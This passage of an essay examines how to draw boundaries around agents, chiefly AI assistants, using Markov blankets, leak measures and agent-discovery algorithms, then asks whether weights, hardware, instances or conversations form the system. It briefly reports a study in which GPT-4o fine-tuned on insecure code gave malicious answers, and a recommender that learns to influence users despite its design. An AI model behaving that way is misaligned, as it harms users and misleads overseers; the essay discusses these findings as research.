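A blanket is defined by the probabilities before anyone looks, so waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help. Demski adds that in a model where every value is already known, everything is trivially independent of everything else, so any set of nodes would be a blanket. If the modeller instead gives the grasshopper its own node, which represents it wherever it lands, they have already picked out the grasshopper and no longer need a blanket to find it.

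John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. Demski had in mind what Wentworth calls a structural blanket, a set of nodes that cuts the graph in two. More generally, a blanket can be any random variable that makes two groups of variables independent, and the modeller can calculate it from the state of the world in whatever way is needed. Demski's examples are the temperature of an animal's skin and the light falling on it. These remain well defined as the animal moves, though no fixed region of space contains them.

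Wentworth then objected to his own reply. If nobody knows in advance where the agent will be, presumably nobody knows which function of the variables is its blanket, so the simple picture still lacks something about where the agent is. Demski disagreed, arguing that someone can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on add up to a blanket without knowing where the skin is. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* now carries a note that Demski no longer endorses it, with a pointer to Wentworth's comment.

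But according to Demski, the reply left Eisenstat only "somewhat satisfied", because a blanket that doesn't come from an underlying causal graph may lack other properties that people wanted from it. Demski guesses that the main loss is causal direction. Critch wants to call part of the boundary input and part of it output, and it is hard to say what acts on what when the variables have no place in a causal graph.

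A process that migrates between servers is a simple case of a moving agent. Suppose two servers each have a one-bit register, and a process keeps its bit B in one of them. At each step the process flips B with probability 0.1, and then a scheduler tosses a fair coin to decide which server will hold the process next. The other server's register gets a random bit from an unrelated job. If the boundary runs around the first server, infiltration is 0.090 bits per step, because the process keeps arriving from the other server. A boundary around both servers also includes the unrelated job.

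The same world can also be described by B, the unrelated bit, and the number of the server that the process is on. This description is a one-to-one recoding of the two registers and the location. With B inside the boundary and the other two variables outside, there is no infiltration or exfiltration, and the boundary follows the process from machine to machine. The freedom to recode makes a good boundary possible here, although it spoiled one in the case of the note. A rule that allowed only physically simple variables would have preserved the good boundary in that case but ruled out this one.

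Demski's worry about causal direction also looks less serious for software than for grasshoppers. To set B, an experimenter has to write to whichever register the process currently occupies. This would be an odd intervention for grasshoppers in a field, but it is routine on a computer because the scheduler keeps a record of where each process is. An engineer can use that record to write to the process and watch what changes. The causal arrows into and out of B are then as real as any others in the machine, provided the record is right. If the scheduler copies the process and leaves the original running, "the register that the process occupies" no longer refers to a single register, and the modeller has to decide what B means.

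Critch's measures keep part of what Demski fears losing, because they have a direction in time, but they don't establish causation. According to the summary of their conversation, Demski would like a definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary". He doesn't know of a framework that provides one, but he sees no fundamental reason why a suitable mathematical structure couldn't exist.

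### Does the boundary belong to the world or to the model?

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) makes a more general criticism of Friston's use of blankets. It distinguishes two things that share the name. A Pearl blanket is a tool for inference, which a statistician uses to work out which variables matter for estimating another one and which she can ignore. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary in the world, such as the surface of a cell or the limit of a mind. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that many researchers move from the first to the second as if the mathematics justified it, when the step requires extra philosophical premises.

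The main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A patient's spinal neurons can fire because her brain sends a command or because a doctor taps her knee with a hammer. If the modeller treats the command as the internal state and the neurons' firing as the active state it causes, the blanket that marks the patient's boundary has to include the hammer. This is because someone who knows that the neurons fired and that no hammer struck can infer that the patient meant to kick. Counting the spinal neurons as internal doesn't solve the problem, because the leg's movement then becomes the active state, and the boundary has to include a stranger who kicks the leg instead.

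Critch's version avoids this result because it conditions only on the present state, not on later effects, so the hammer can stay in the environment. But if the neurons are the active boundary and the model includes nothing between them and the hammer, the tap counts as infiltration. A finer model of the same knee, with the stretched tendon added as a passive boundary, has no infiltration as long as its time step is short enough to register the stretch before the neurons fire.

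A boundary is supposed to contain the causes closest to the inside, but Bruineberg and colleagues argue that a finer model can always reveal a closer one. They quote the philosopher Michael Anderson, who argues that the search for the cause nearest to the brain leads past the retina and the fingertip to the chemicals at the last synapse. The data don't determine how fine a model should be either. Statisticians usually prefer the simplest model that accounts for their measurements, and brain scanner measurements can't support a model of single neurons. The Markov blankets a researcher finds therefore depend on the instruments, background assumptions, computing power and the problem at hand.

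An earlier version of the paper describes a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which a blanket seems to form by itself in a soup of particles. The particles move through a viscous fluid and affect each other at short range. At the end of the run, Friston records which particles influence which and takes the eight most densely connected as the internal states. He has to choose these before he can calculate the blanket, which consists of their direct causes, their effects and the other causes of those effects. The blanket surrounds the eight like a membrane. But Bruineberg and colleagues point out that he counts only electrochemical influences, though the particles also exert mechanical forces on each other. They also note that he assumes the soup has settled down when the run stops, and that he decides in advance how many particles go inside.

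Defenders of the stronger reading reply that the modeller discovers the boundary rather than choosing it. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2019 paper by Ramstead and colleagues, who say that blankets result from a system's own dynamics and describe themselves as "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries". The soup simulation supports this view only weakly, because so much of the result depends on decisions about what to count.

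I think a more modest defence is better, on which a system can have several real boundaries rather than one correct one. National borders and river basins divide the same land differently, but that doesn't make rivers a product of the map. Similarly, a theory can describe something real even if we need extra assumptions to identify the relevant boundary. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) take a related line in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*. They welcome the distinction between tool and reality but think a sharp split hides a continuum.

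In a commentary printed with the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues, Suzuki, Miyahara and Miyazono agree that there is a gap between Markov blankets and real boundaries, and they attribute it to organisms making their own boundaries. A cell's metabolism, for example, keeps rebuilding the membrane that holds it together. In Friston's account, the blanket has to exist before the system can act, so the account leaves out how action produces the blanket. Critch's requirement that a living system maintain its own boundary partly addresses this omission, and it gives a reason to prefer the cell's membrane to a line drawn through the middle of the cell. The requirement is less helpful for the migrating process, because the scheduler maintains that process's boundary.

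Bruineberg and colleagues are right that the mathematics doesn't determine which variables to use, as the three-bit example of recoding the note shows. But once the modeller has fixed the variables, the mechanisms and the time step, those choices determine the leak, and a modeller who expected a clean boundary can turn out to be wrong.

### Arbitrary choices and choices that serve a purpose

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about agents in general in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, from the perspective of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and reward. On the account they adopt, a system has agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of them. They argue that judging each of these requires a separate commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.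 For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has a goal if the standard for what counts as a goal is loose enough.

For the boundary, they use an example from Jiang (2019) of a learning program built on a neural network. The modeller could put the whole network and its random number generator inside the agent, or only the last few layers, making the earlier layers part of the environment. This choice can change standard quantities in the theory, such as the best available policy. For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues (2023), who look for agents by intervening on a causal model and acknowledge that the result depends on the variables in it. So although intervention helped with the user's bit and the migrating process, the modeller still has to choose the variables.

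Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, but I think their argument shows only that the answer depends on a choice. A choice can be necessary without being arbitrary, as their own example from Niels Bohr suggests. Bohr said that whether a stick is part of the person holding it depends on the activity. Once someone specifies the activity, an answer can be right or wrong.

We can treat a modeller's choice as arbitrary if two modellers who agree on the facts and the boundary's purpose could still choose differently, and the boundary would move as a result. If the facts and the purpose settle the choice, it is relative to a purpose, and each modeller can check the other's work. By this test, the number of particles that Friston puts inside the boundary looks arbitrary, at least as Bruineberg and colleagues describe it. So does a limit of 0.11 bits instead of 0.1, if nobody can say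 what difference the extra 0.01 bits would make.

Most of the modeller's choices are different for a booking assistant. The travel agency might want a boundary so that it can repeat a laboratory's test or keep one passenger's data from reaching another, and these aims require different models.

| Choice | To repeat a test result | To keep one passenger's data from another |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Everything that could change the score, including instructions and stored notes | Every place where passenger data can sit, including logs and shared files |
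| Probabilities | The tasks used in the test | Ordinary requests, and also people who try to extract the data |
| Time step | One whole task | One request or less |
| Tolerated leak | Less than the variation between repeated runs | Too little to reveal a booking code, even in the worst case |

Two engineers with the same aim could still disagree about details, but they could test those details. Neither column gives a single correct boundary for the assistant, and the agency doesn't need one.

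Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and that they neither formally define a frame nor give a proof. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might serve as a principle, following Daniel Dennett's view that it is most useful to understand certain systems as agents. If such a principle determined the frame, the choice would no longer be arbitrary in their sense, although someone would still have to specify what the predictions are for.

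The boundary might even depend on the purposes of the system inside it. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), another commentary on the same paper, starts from the difference between observing and intervening. It argues that a creature needs a model of its own boundary to tell which changes in the world its actions caused, and suggests that this puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", where the beholder is both the creature and the scientist who studies it.

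The dependence of boundaries on the modeller's purpose matters more for Critch's proposal than for engineering, because he hoped that agents with very different values could recognise the same boundaries. To do so, they need to share at least the purpose that the boundary depends on. Leaving each other's decisions alone might be enough of a shared purpose, and it requires much less than agreement about what is good. But it also has to be clear whose purpose counts. An assistant tidying a customer's calendar has good reason to treat her file of notes as part of the environment, where it can edit freely, while she may rely on the file as she relies on her memory. The assistant's model and the customer's can both have zero leakage when each is measured with its own variables.

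## Algorithms that search for boundaries in data

So far, a person has drawn each boundary by hand and then measured the leak across it. A search algorithm instead takes recordings of many variables and proposes where the boundary should go. If a program could do this without hints, two parties with different values could run it on the same recording and get the same boundary, which is close to what Critch hoped for.

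Researchers have tried at least three approaches to finding boundaries. One groups variables that share information, another fits a simple model of the whole system with an inside and an outside, and a third looks for choices that change when their consequences change. All three leave some decisions to whoever runs the program.

### Clustering variables that share information

Gunnar Zarncke, who founded the German alignment nonprofit aintelope, published a method called Unsupervised Agent Discovery in December 2025. Its input is a table of numbers with one column per variable and one row per time step. The columns have no names, because a name like "position of player 1" already assigns the variable to an agent. The program then works as follows:

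1. Drop the variables that hardly ever change. A person sets the threshold.
2. Measure the mutual information between variables and group them into N clusters, using a standard routine that starts with single variables and keeps joining the closest groups. A person chooses the starting N and how to measure closeness between groups.
3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, up to a tolerance ε that a person sets.
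4. If the test fails, reduce N and go back to step 2.
5. Sort the variables in each cluster into sensory, active and internal ones, and treat everything else as its environment.

In the notation used for Critch's measures, the test in step 3 is

I(V′; E′ | V,A,P) ≤ ε

Someone who knows the cluster's present state should find that its next inside and its next environment share at most ε bits.

The shared-note world is small enough to run this procedure by hand. At any one moment, the note and the assistant's context share 0.531 bits, while the user's bit shares nothing with either because a coin has just reset it. Suppose the program starts with three clusters of one variable each and a tolerance of 0.1 bits, and counts everything in a cluster as inside. The context fails the test because its next value and the next note still share 0.211 bits. The program then tries two clusters. It joins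 the note to the context, which puts the note inside the assistant and leaves the user outside, and finds no leak. With a tolerance of 0.25 bits, it would have stopped at three clusters.

The zero in that result is misleading because this test, like the single-moment blanket condition, misses the user's delayed effect on the note. Critch's infiltration for this cut is 0.108 bits, which exceeds the same tolerance of 0.1, so a program that tested infiltration instead would merge the user, the note and the assistant into one system.

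Zarncke saw similar mergers when he ran his program on simulated controllers, simple state machines in a common environment. If the controllers shared resources or interacted in other ways, the program quickly joined them into a single agent. He considers this reasonable, since things that interact don't meet a strict blanket condition. But a customer and a booking assistant interact constantly, so a strict tolerance would tend to merge them too. Zarncke expects useful boundaries to leak a little and to lie where an agent can turn inputs into outputs effectively. He suggests choosing the tolerance ε by how well it supports prediction, but someone must still decide which predictions matter.

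The program also tends to misclassify variables that rarely change. Zarncke rewrote his controllers to change state more often, so his successful runs show how the method performs on data prepared for it. He suggests that a practical version should flag rarely changing variables instead of classifying them. Such variables can matter for safety. For example, a setting that blocks payments might change once a year and still be the most important variable in the system.

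Third, he finds that agents that behave identically count as one. Several solar panels in different places that respond to sunlight in exactly the same way end up in one cluster, and the blanket test confirms them as a single agent because nothing in the recording distinguishes them.

Zarncke also sketches a way to look for memory inside an agent that the program has found, but hasn't implemented it. An internal variable would count as memory if adding its past values to the present values of the agent's other variables improves predictions of the agent's next internal state. A variable that merely changes slowly can also pass this test.

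Zarncke has several doubts about applying the method to language models. A model may run on many computers and depend on human operators, so the recording may leave out something that influences several parts at once. Such a hidden common cause can move the boundary or prevent the program from separating the agents. For tracking agents that move, he considers slot-based methods, which divide a scene into a set of objects, but agents that run on top of a language model are hard to find this way. The system may also change during the recording, possibly in response to the search. However, developers can record the inside of an AI system, which they can't do with a person. Zarncke concludes that the method doesn't yet discover agents in real-world data.

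Hallgren's *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut* uses a standard problem from graph theory instead of clustering. It connects the variables in a network, weights each link by mutual information, and uses the Stoer–Wagner algorithm to find the links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits the network in two. Hallgren claims that finding a blanket and finding a minimum cut are the same problem. This can't be true in general if the weights compare only pairs of variables. In the example of the two coins and the light that shows whether they match, every pair shares zero bits, so every cut has zero weight, even though the two coins together determine the light. Zarncke's clustering step also misses this kind of dependence when it relies on pairs.

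### Labels that move with the object

A boundary around Demski's grasshopper has to be able to move with it. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) allows this by relabeling every recorded element as outside, boundary or inside at each time step. A patch of burning fuse can therefore belong to the environment at one moment and to the flame at the next.

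Behind the labels, the algorithm fits a small hidden model of the whole system. It has three groups of variables: s for the outside, b for the boundary and z for the inside. Apart from constants, the equations are:

s′ = A₁s + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃s + A₄b + A₅z + noise

z′ = A₆b + A₇z + noise

The program learns each A, a table of coefficients, from the data. The equation for the inside has no s in it and the equation for the outside has no z, so the inside and outside can influence each other only through b. An element's label determines which of the three groups generates its measurements. Similarly, an element's label cannot change from outside to inside without first changing to boundary.

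The program starts from a guess, then repeatedly estimates the probable label of each element at each moment, the values of the hidden variables and the coefficients, in that order. Beck and Ramstead train each model for 50 rounds, repeat this at least ten times and keep the run with the highest evidence lower bound, a score that rises with the model's fit to the data and falls with unnecessary complexity.

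They need the penalty for complexity because blankets are far too common. Every snapshot of every microscopic element has one, they say, and allowing blankets to move increases the number enormously. They therefore choose the labels that give the simplest description of how the whole system behaves. They acknowledge that this criterion is an extra principle, and they don't claim that the resulting objects have any special metaphysical status. At least when a model with separate parts predicts the data more economically, the criterion excludes the boundary around everything, which was the problem with simple leak-minimisation.

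Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on four simulations. One was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method with fixed labels found one object centred on the middle ball, whatever the balls were doing. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. The boundary consisted of balls that were briefly colliding, so it was empty most of the time. In the second most common solution, the still balls were the boundary, a moving ball on one side was the object, and one on the other side was the environment. Both solutions make sense to a person watching, although the still balls are the environment in the first and the boundary in the second.

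The second solution also shows that the model doesn't determine which side is the agent. Swapping the inside and the outside leaves its equations unchanged, so calling the left ball the object and the right ball the environment is only a convention.

The data for the burning fuse were temperature, fuel and oxygen supply at 200 places and 800 moments, in 200 simulated burns. In the best run, the algorithm labelled the flame as an object that moved along the fuse, with a boundary in front and another behind, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. Other runs, which scored lower, labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object. Oddly, the hidden variables for the environment tracked the flame's position, while those for the inside of the object tracked how much heat the flame released. A variable that represents an object may therefore be outside that object's boundary.

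The Lorenz attractor is a mathematical system in which a single point circles two regions, switching between them unpredictably. The algorithm labeled the point "object" near one region and "environment" near the other, with the boundary in between. These labels mark phases of one thing over time, so a boundary the algorithm finds doesn't always separate two things.

In the last simulation, particles that attract and repel each other formed something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed the algorithm up to 11 objects, and it used five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. Some of these are different stages of the same structure. The labels of eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing.

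These results are promising for boundaries that move, which neither Zarncke's clusters nor a fixed list of variables can follow. But the algorithm was judged partly on whether its labels largely agreed with human intuition, so the simulations can't show how well it would work on a system about which people's intuitions conflict, such as an assistant with shared files.

A person also has to choose what to record and set the maximum number of objects, the number of hidden variables for each group, and the number of "roles". Roles are sub-labels that let one label cover elements that behave differently, such as burnt and unburnt fuse, which both belong to the environment. The equations are linear, so the program treats nonlinear behaviour as noise. The current version also assumes that label changes don't depend on the hidden variables, although the general theory lets the boundary influence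 these changes. Beck and Ramstead say that, because of these two simplifications, the algorithm divides systems sensibly but can't be relied on for prediction.

Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, applies the method to product design and points out another limitation, which is that the algorithm finds the blanket the data support best, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean or do. A designer wants the surface that makes a cup work, which may not be the most statistically natural one. Possati therefore adds requirements, such as volume or a comfortable temperature, and lowers the score of any model that violates them. For a cup divided into small regions, the requirements for tea and for a travel mug give a boundary of six regions, while those for espresso give a boundary of eleven.

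Possati also proposes a way to check how far the data alone determine the boundary. Before adding any requirements, the program compares the scores of the two best partitions. If the gap is large, moderate requirements won't change the boundary, but if it is close to zero, a small change in the designer's requirements can move it. For an AI system, the same check would show whether two engineers with different aims could expect to find the same boundary.

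### Changing what an action does

The methods of Zarncke and of Beck and Ramstead rely only on observation. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the intervention method that Abel and colleagues used to identify the source of an action. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

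The method pairs each ordinary variable with a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. For a thermostat in a cold room, the ordinary variables are the switch, the temperature and the occupant's comfort. Their mechanisms are the thermostat's rule for setting the switch, the way the switch affects the temperature, and the temperature that counts as comfortable. If "on" makes the room warm 90 per cent of the time, "off" leaves it cold 90 per cent of the time, and the occupant wants it warm, then a thermostat that sets the switch to "on" keeps the occupant comfortable 90 per cent of the time.

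Now an experimenter reverses the wiring, so that "on" usually leaves the room cold and "off" usually warms it. The installed thermostat still chooses "on", and comfort drops to 10 per cent. The thermostat alone is not an agent, because its rule didn't respond to the change. But its manufacturer would have built in the opposite rule if she had known about the wiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

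The complete procedure has four steps:

1. List the variables and their mechanisms.
2. For each pair, hold everything else fixed, change one and see whether the other responds. If it does, draw an arrow.
3. For each arrow between two mechanisms, repeat the experiment with certain effects cut off, to find out whether the response is aimed at a goal or only at a means to one.
4. Label the variables as decisions, goals or neither, and assign decisions and goals that are linked to the same agent.

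In step 3 for the thermostat with its manufacturer, the manufacturer changes the rule if the occupant starts to prefer a cold room. She no longer has a reason to change it if the experimenter disconnects the switch from the heater, since the switch then does nothing. So the switch is a decision and comfort is its goal. The temperature is only a means to comfort, because the manufacturer would stop caring how the switch affects it if the occupant were equally comfortable in a warm or a cold room. The test assumes that the manufacturer never changes the rule without a reason, because a random change would look like a response.

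Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available policy, which real people and AI systems rarely do. Another is that the experimenter can set each mechanism to any possible rule and let the agent adapt. A third excludes agents with a shared goal. In a model of a robot that helps a human and has the same goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as an error to fix in future work. The procedure would therefore also fail to separate an AI assistant from its user if the assistant wanted exactly what the user wanted.

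The number of agents also depends on how detailed the model is. In a common design for learning systems, a "critic" predicts the reward of each action and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model of this system contains two agents and a coarser one contains a single agent. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate.

The choice of what to include affects language models too. A system's policy is usually frozen after training, so Kenton and colleagues classify the training process as an agent but generally not the trained policy. A deployed language model, even with frozen weights, can still respond to a change described in its prompt. If the booking tool's "confirm" and "cancel" commands swap functions and the prompt mentions it, the assistant may swap its choices. This looks like the adaptation the test is meant to find, and Kenton and colleagues allow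 humans to be told about changes in ordinary language. But the assistant could also be described as applying the same fixed rule to a new observation.

The definitions don't settle this dispute, because they give no criterion for what counts as a mechanism. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises this objection, arguing that a modeller can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent in only one version. Its alternative avoids the problem by using ordinary causal models.

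When the test works, it identifies decisions, which are close to Critch's active boundary, and the goals they serve. It doesn't return a boundary in Critch's sense, because it doesn't show which files or calculations lie inside the agent. It can, however, reveal influence that a description of the system might hide. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system trained to maximise the clicks that a model of the user predicts, a design meant to remove any incentive to manipulate real people. If the developers build that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations also changes what the system learns to recommend, so the system would be adapting to its influence on users despite the design.

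### Cost and remaining choices

The first half of Zarncke's method is easy to compute, since comparing every pair among 1,000 variables takes about half a million calculations. The blanket test is harder because it conditions on the whole cluster. Twenty variables with two values each have about a million combinations, and without further assumptions, the recording has to contain many examples of most of the combinations that matter. Zarncke worries that the amount of computation grows combinatorially. He argues that an efficient algorithm should exist because humans learn to spot agents in complex data. But humans may do this with the help of built-in assumptions about what agents look like, and he wants to avoid such assumptions.

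Beck and Ramstead point out that finding Markov blankets is NP-hard even when the blankets don't move, so no known method is fast in every case. Thirty elements with three possible labels already have about 200 trillion labellings. Their algorithm improves one guess step by step instead of checking them all, but it can get stuck on a solution that isn't the best. Possati states that the main computation in each round of his variant is proportional to T × N × d², where T is the number of time steps, N the number of elements and d the number of hidden variables. The cup example had 50 time steps, 30 elements and 12 hidden variables, and took less than five seconds on an ordinary processor.

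By the same formula, 40 rounds on a recording of 250,000 internal values of a language model over 10,000 tokens would take about 14 trillion basic operations, which a modern graphics processor could do in seconds. Computing power is therefore probably not the main obstacle. It is less clear whether a linear model with 12 hidden variables could capture anything useful about a language model, and each increase in d makes the search take more computation.

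The main drawback of *Discovering Agents* is the number of experiments it requires. The thermostat has three variables and three mechanisms, and if each had only two settings, step 2 would need up to 480 comparisons. With ten variables and ten mechanisms, the number rises to about 100 million. Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient methods, but these usually require further assumptions. The experimenter also has to wait for the system to adapt after each change to a mechanism.

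| | Unsupervised Agent Discovery | Dynamic Markov blanket detection | *Discovering Agents* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Long recordings, including internal variables | Recordings of many elements over time | Results of experiments on variables and mechanisms |
| Interventions | None | None | Essential |
| Main cost | Enough samples to test large clusters | Repeated runs to avoid poor solutions | The number of experiments |
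| What it finds | Clusters with sensory, active and internal variables | Labels that can move between elements | Decisions, goals and the agents they belong to |
| What a person still decides | Variables, sampling rate, activity threshold, starting number of clusters, tolerated leak | Elements, maximum number of objects, hidden variables, roles, form of the equations | Variables, level of detail, what counts as a mechanism, whether training or design is part of the system |

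All three methods still depend on which variables a person chooses. The two that use only observations can also mistake a common cause for a connection between variables. An experimenter can tell the difference by changing one variable and holding the rest fixed.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a run of any of these algorithms on a deployed language-model system. Zarncke's project continues, and Foresight Institute's 2026 project page, *Gunnar Zarncke*, describes the goal as giving regulators tools to detect agents without relying on what designers say about them, but it reports no results. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose a way to characterise agency in AI systems, but one criterion is that an action can be traced to internal states, so someone must first decide which states are internal.

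The booking assistant's weights don't change during use, so the activity filter in Zarncke's program would remove them in step 1, before the program compared them with anything. Beck and Ramstead's equations describe quantities that vary smoothly, such as temperature, and would need adapting to text. The method in *Discovering Agents* looks the easiest to try on a small scale. Kenton and colleagues expect it to be most practical where experiments take little effort, as they do in software. An engineer could swap "confirm" and "cancel" in a test copy of the booking tool, with and without telling the assistant, and count how often its choices change.

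## Weights, hardware, instances and conversations

An engineer who swaps "confirm" and "cancel" in a test copy of the booking tool must still decide whether she is testing the trained weights, the machines that run them, the model's run through one conversation, or the whole conversation, even if several models take turns in it. Each could be the core of the system, to which prompts, tools and files attach.

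Philosophers have compared the same four candidates to work out what people are talking to when they use a chatbot. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for the conversation, which he calls a thread. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, favour the model's run through the conversation, which they call a virtual instance. Unlike Critch, these philosophers are asking about minds, but many of their arguments are about which processes hold together and which influence each other, so they also apply to boundaries.

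Chalmers sets five conditions for the right candidate. It should itself process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through the conversation, have apparent beliefs and desires that fit together, really have the states it appears to have, and form a single system.

### The weights

The best argument for the weights is that they stay the same while everything else changes. Every conversation with the booking assistant uses the same trained numbers, whichever server handles it, and the model's knowledge and habits come from them. Changing them can alter behaviour in every conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, while a control model trained on secure code did not.

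Chalmers gives three reasons why the customer isn't talking to the weights. A model, meaning the function that the weights define, is an abstract object that might never run on any machine. It doesn't change during a conversation, although whatever the customer is talking to seems to take in what she types. It also behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it.

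Information measures can't settle whether a model's weights belong inside the boundary. Fixed weights have zero entropy, so including or excluding them doesn't change how much information leaks across it.

The shared-note example shows how much depends on the word "fixed". Suppose the developer has two checkpoints, or saved versions of the weights. With one, the assistant copies the note into its context, and with the other it copies the note's opposite. If a bit W records which checkpoint is running, the next context is

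C′ = M XOR W

Here W stands for the weights, not for the complete state of the world as in Critch's formulas. As in the earlier cut with no leak, the context C is inside, the note M is the passive boundary, and the user's bit U is outside. Whichever checkpoint is chosen runs for the whole history.

| What the modeller assumes | Infiltration with W inside (bits per step) | Infiltration with W outside (bits per step) |
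|---|---|---|
| One known checkpoint | 0 | 0 |
| Either checkpoint, with equal probability | 0 | 0.469 |
| The second checkpoint with a probability of 1 per cent | 0 | 0.056 |

The leak is 0.469 bits because an observer who doesn't know the checkpoint W can't tell whether the present context shows the previous note or its opposite. The next context will match the present one unless the note has just changed, which happens one time in ten, so the remaining uncertainty is h(0.1). Learning W removes that uncertainty. An observer who remembered the previous note could work out W from that note and the present context, and the leak would be zero, but Critch's formula conditions only on the present.

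The first two rows differ only in whether the modeller considers the other checkpoint; the assistant operates the same way in both. The purpose of the boundary can guide that choice. A travel agency that wants to repeat a laboratory's safety test should let W vary, because an unannounced update to the model would make the old result unreliable. If the agency wants to trace the effect one customer's message had yesterday, it can treat W as known.

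If an engineer replaces one checkpoint with the other by hand, every later context flips. The zero in the first row does not reflect the effect of this intervention.

### Hardware and shared servers

A physical instance is a particular piece of hardware running the model over some period. It is a concrete object that changes over time, so it avoids two of Chalmers's objections to the weights. It would also be a useful unit for an operator who needs to find the system and switch it off.

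Hardware and conversations don't correspond one to one. A large model often needs several processors at once, and the service may send one message in a conversation to New York, the next to Texas and the third to California. If the system were a physical instance, the customer would then be talking to a new system at each turn without noticing. Engineers also run many conversations on one processor at the same time, so the outputs of one piece of hardware are no more consistent than the outputs of one set of weights. In the two-server example, the process also moved between servers, so the boundary had to follow it to stop the leak.

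According to *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Chalmers compares an LLM interlocutor to an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may store and display the cart, but shoppers can still add items and find them there later. He considers this virtual object no less real for having no machine of its own. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) argues that asking where the model physically runs is unproductive.

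Sharing a processor also measurably affects the text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) examines why the same prompt can produce different replies even when the software always picks the most probable token. Part of the reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

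The order varies because the software divides long sums among a processor's cores in different ways depending on how many rows there are. When the lab's researchers multiplied a single row by a matrix, first on its own and then together with 2,047 other rows, the result for that row changed. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, but the researchers repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

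On a commercial server, the rows in a batch come from different customers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that "your prompt is silently batched with other users' prompts". The number of people using the service can therefore change the rounding in one customer's calculation, and occasionally the next word. The server as a whole is still deterministic, since the same set of requests always produces the same set of replies. It seems unpredictable to a customer only because they can't see the other requests.

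*Batch-Invariant Kernels*, a blog post that summarises the lab's work, reports that 1,000 replies to one prompt were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 continued one way and 8 the other. If the server's load alone made the difference, the 103rd token carried h(0.008) = 0.067 bits about the load. This is infiltration across a boundary drawn around one request, with the request's own text as the passive boundary.

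Thinking Machines Lab stresses that no content passes between requests here. The extra information is about the number of requests. This may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. *DiFR* (2025) points out that these sub-networks have limited capacity, so the choice of sub-networks for a token can depend on the other sequences in the batch.

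A small leak can also have a large effect. Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that batch size and the number and type of processors can change a model's responses. In models that reason at length before answering, a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning and a less accurate answer.

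Engineers can remove this leak by making the calculations batch-invariant. *CoRun* (2026) calls a calculation batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever the other requests are and wherever it sits among them. Any such calculation has zero infiltration from the other requests, no matter how probable each combination is. This is one of the few cases where engineers already build something very close to an information-theoretic boundary, though they do it to make results reproducible.

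*LLM-42* (2026) reports that making a model's output independent of the other requests in its batch slows serving substantially, and that this affects every request even if only one customer needs a reproducible answer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a popular serving program, added the feature. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta option for it in another program. *God Does Not Play Dice* (October 2026) still treats variation between batches as a normal part of serving language models. A clean boundary between conversations therefore depends partly on how much speed the operator is willing to give up.

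### Instances and threads

A virtual instance is one model as it runs through one conversation, whatever hardware performs each step. It meets most of Chalmers's conditions but may not meet the one for persistence. A service may answer a simple question with a fast model and pass the next question to a slower one that reasons at length. A customer who sees a single assistant would then be talking to at least two virtual instances.

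Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a sequence of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. If the customer mentions that she can't fly before noon, the next model receives her remark and can act on it. The drawback is that the system is spread over several machines and sets of weights, which may differ in ability and temperament.

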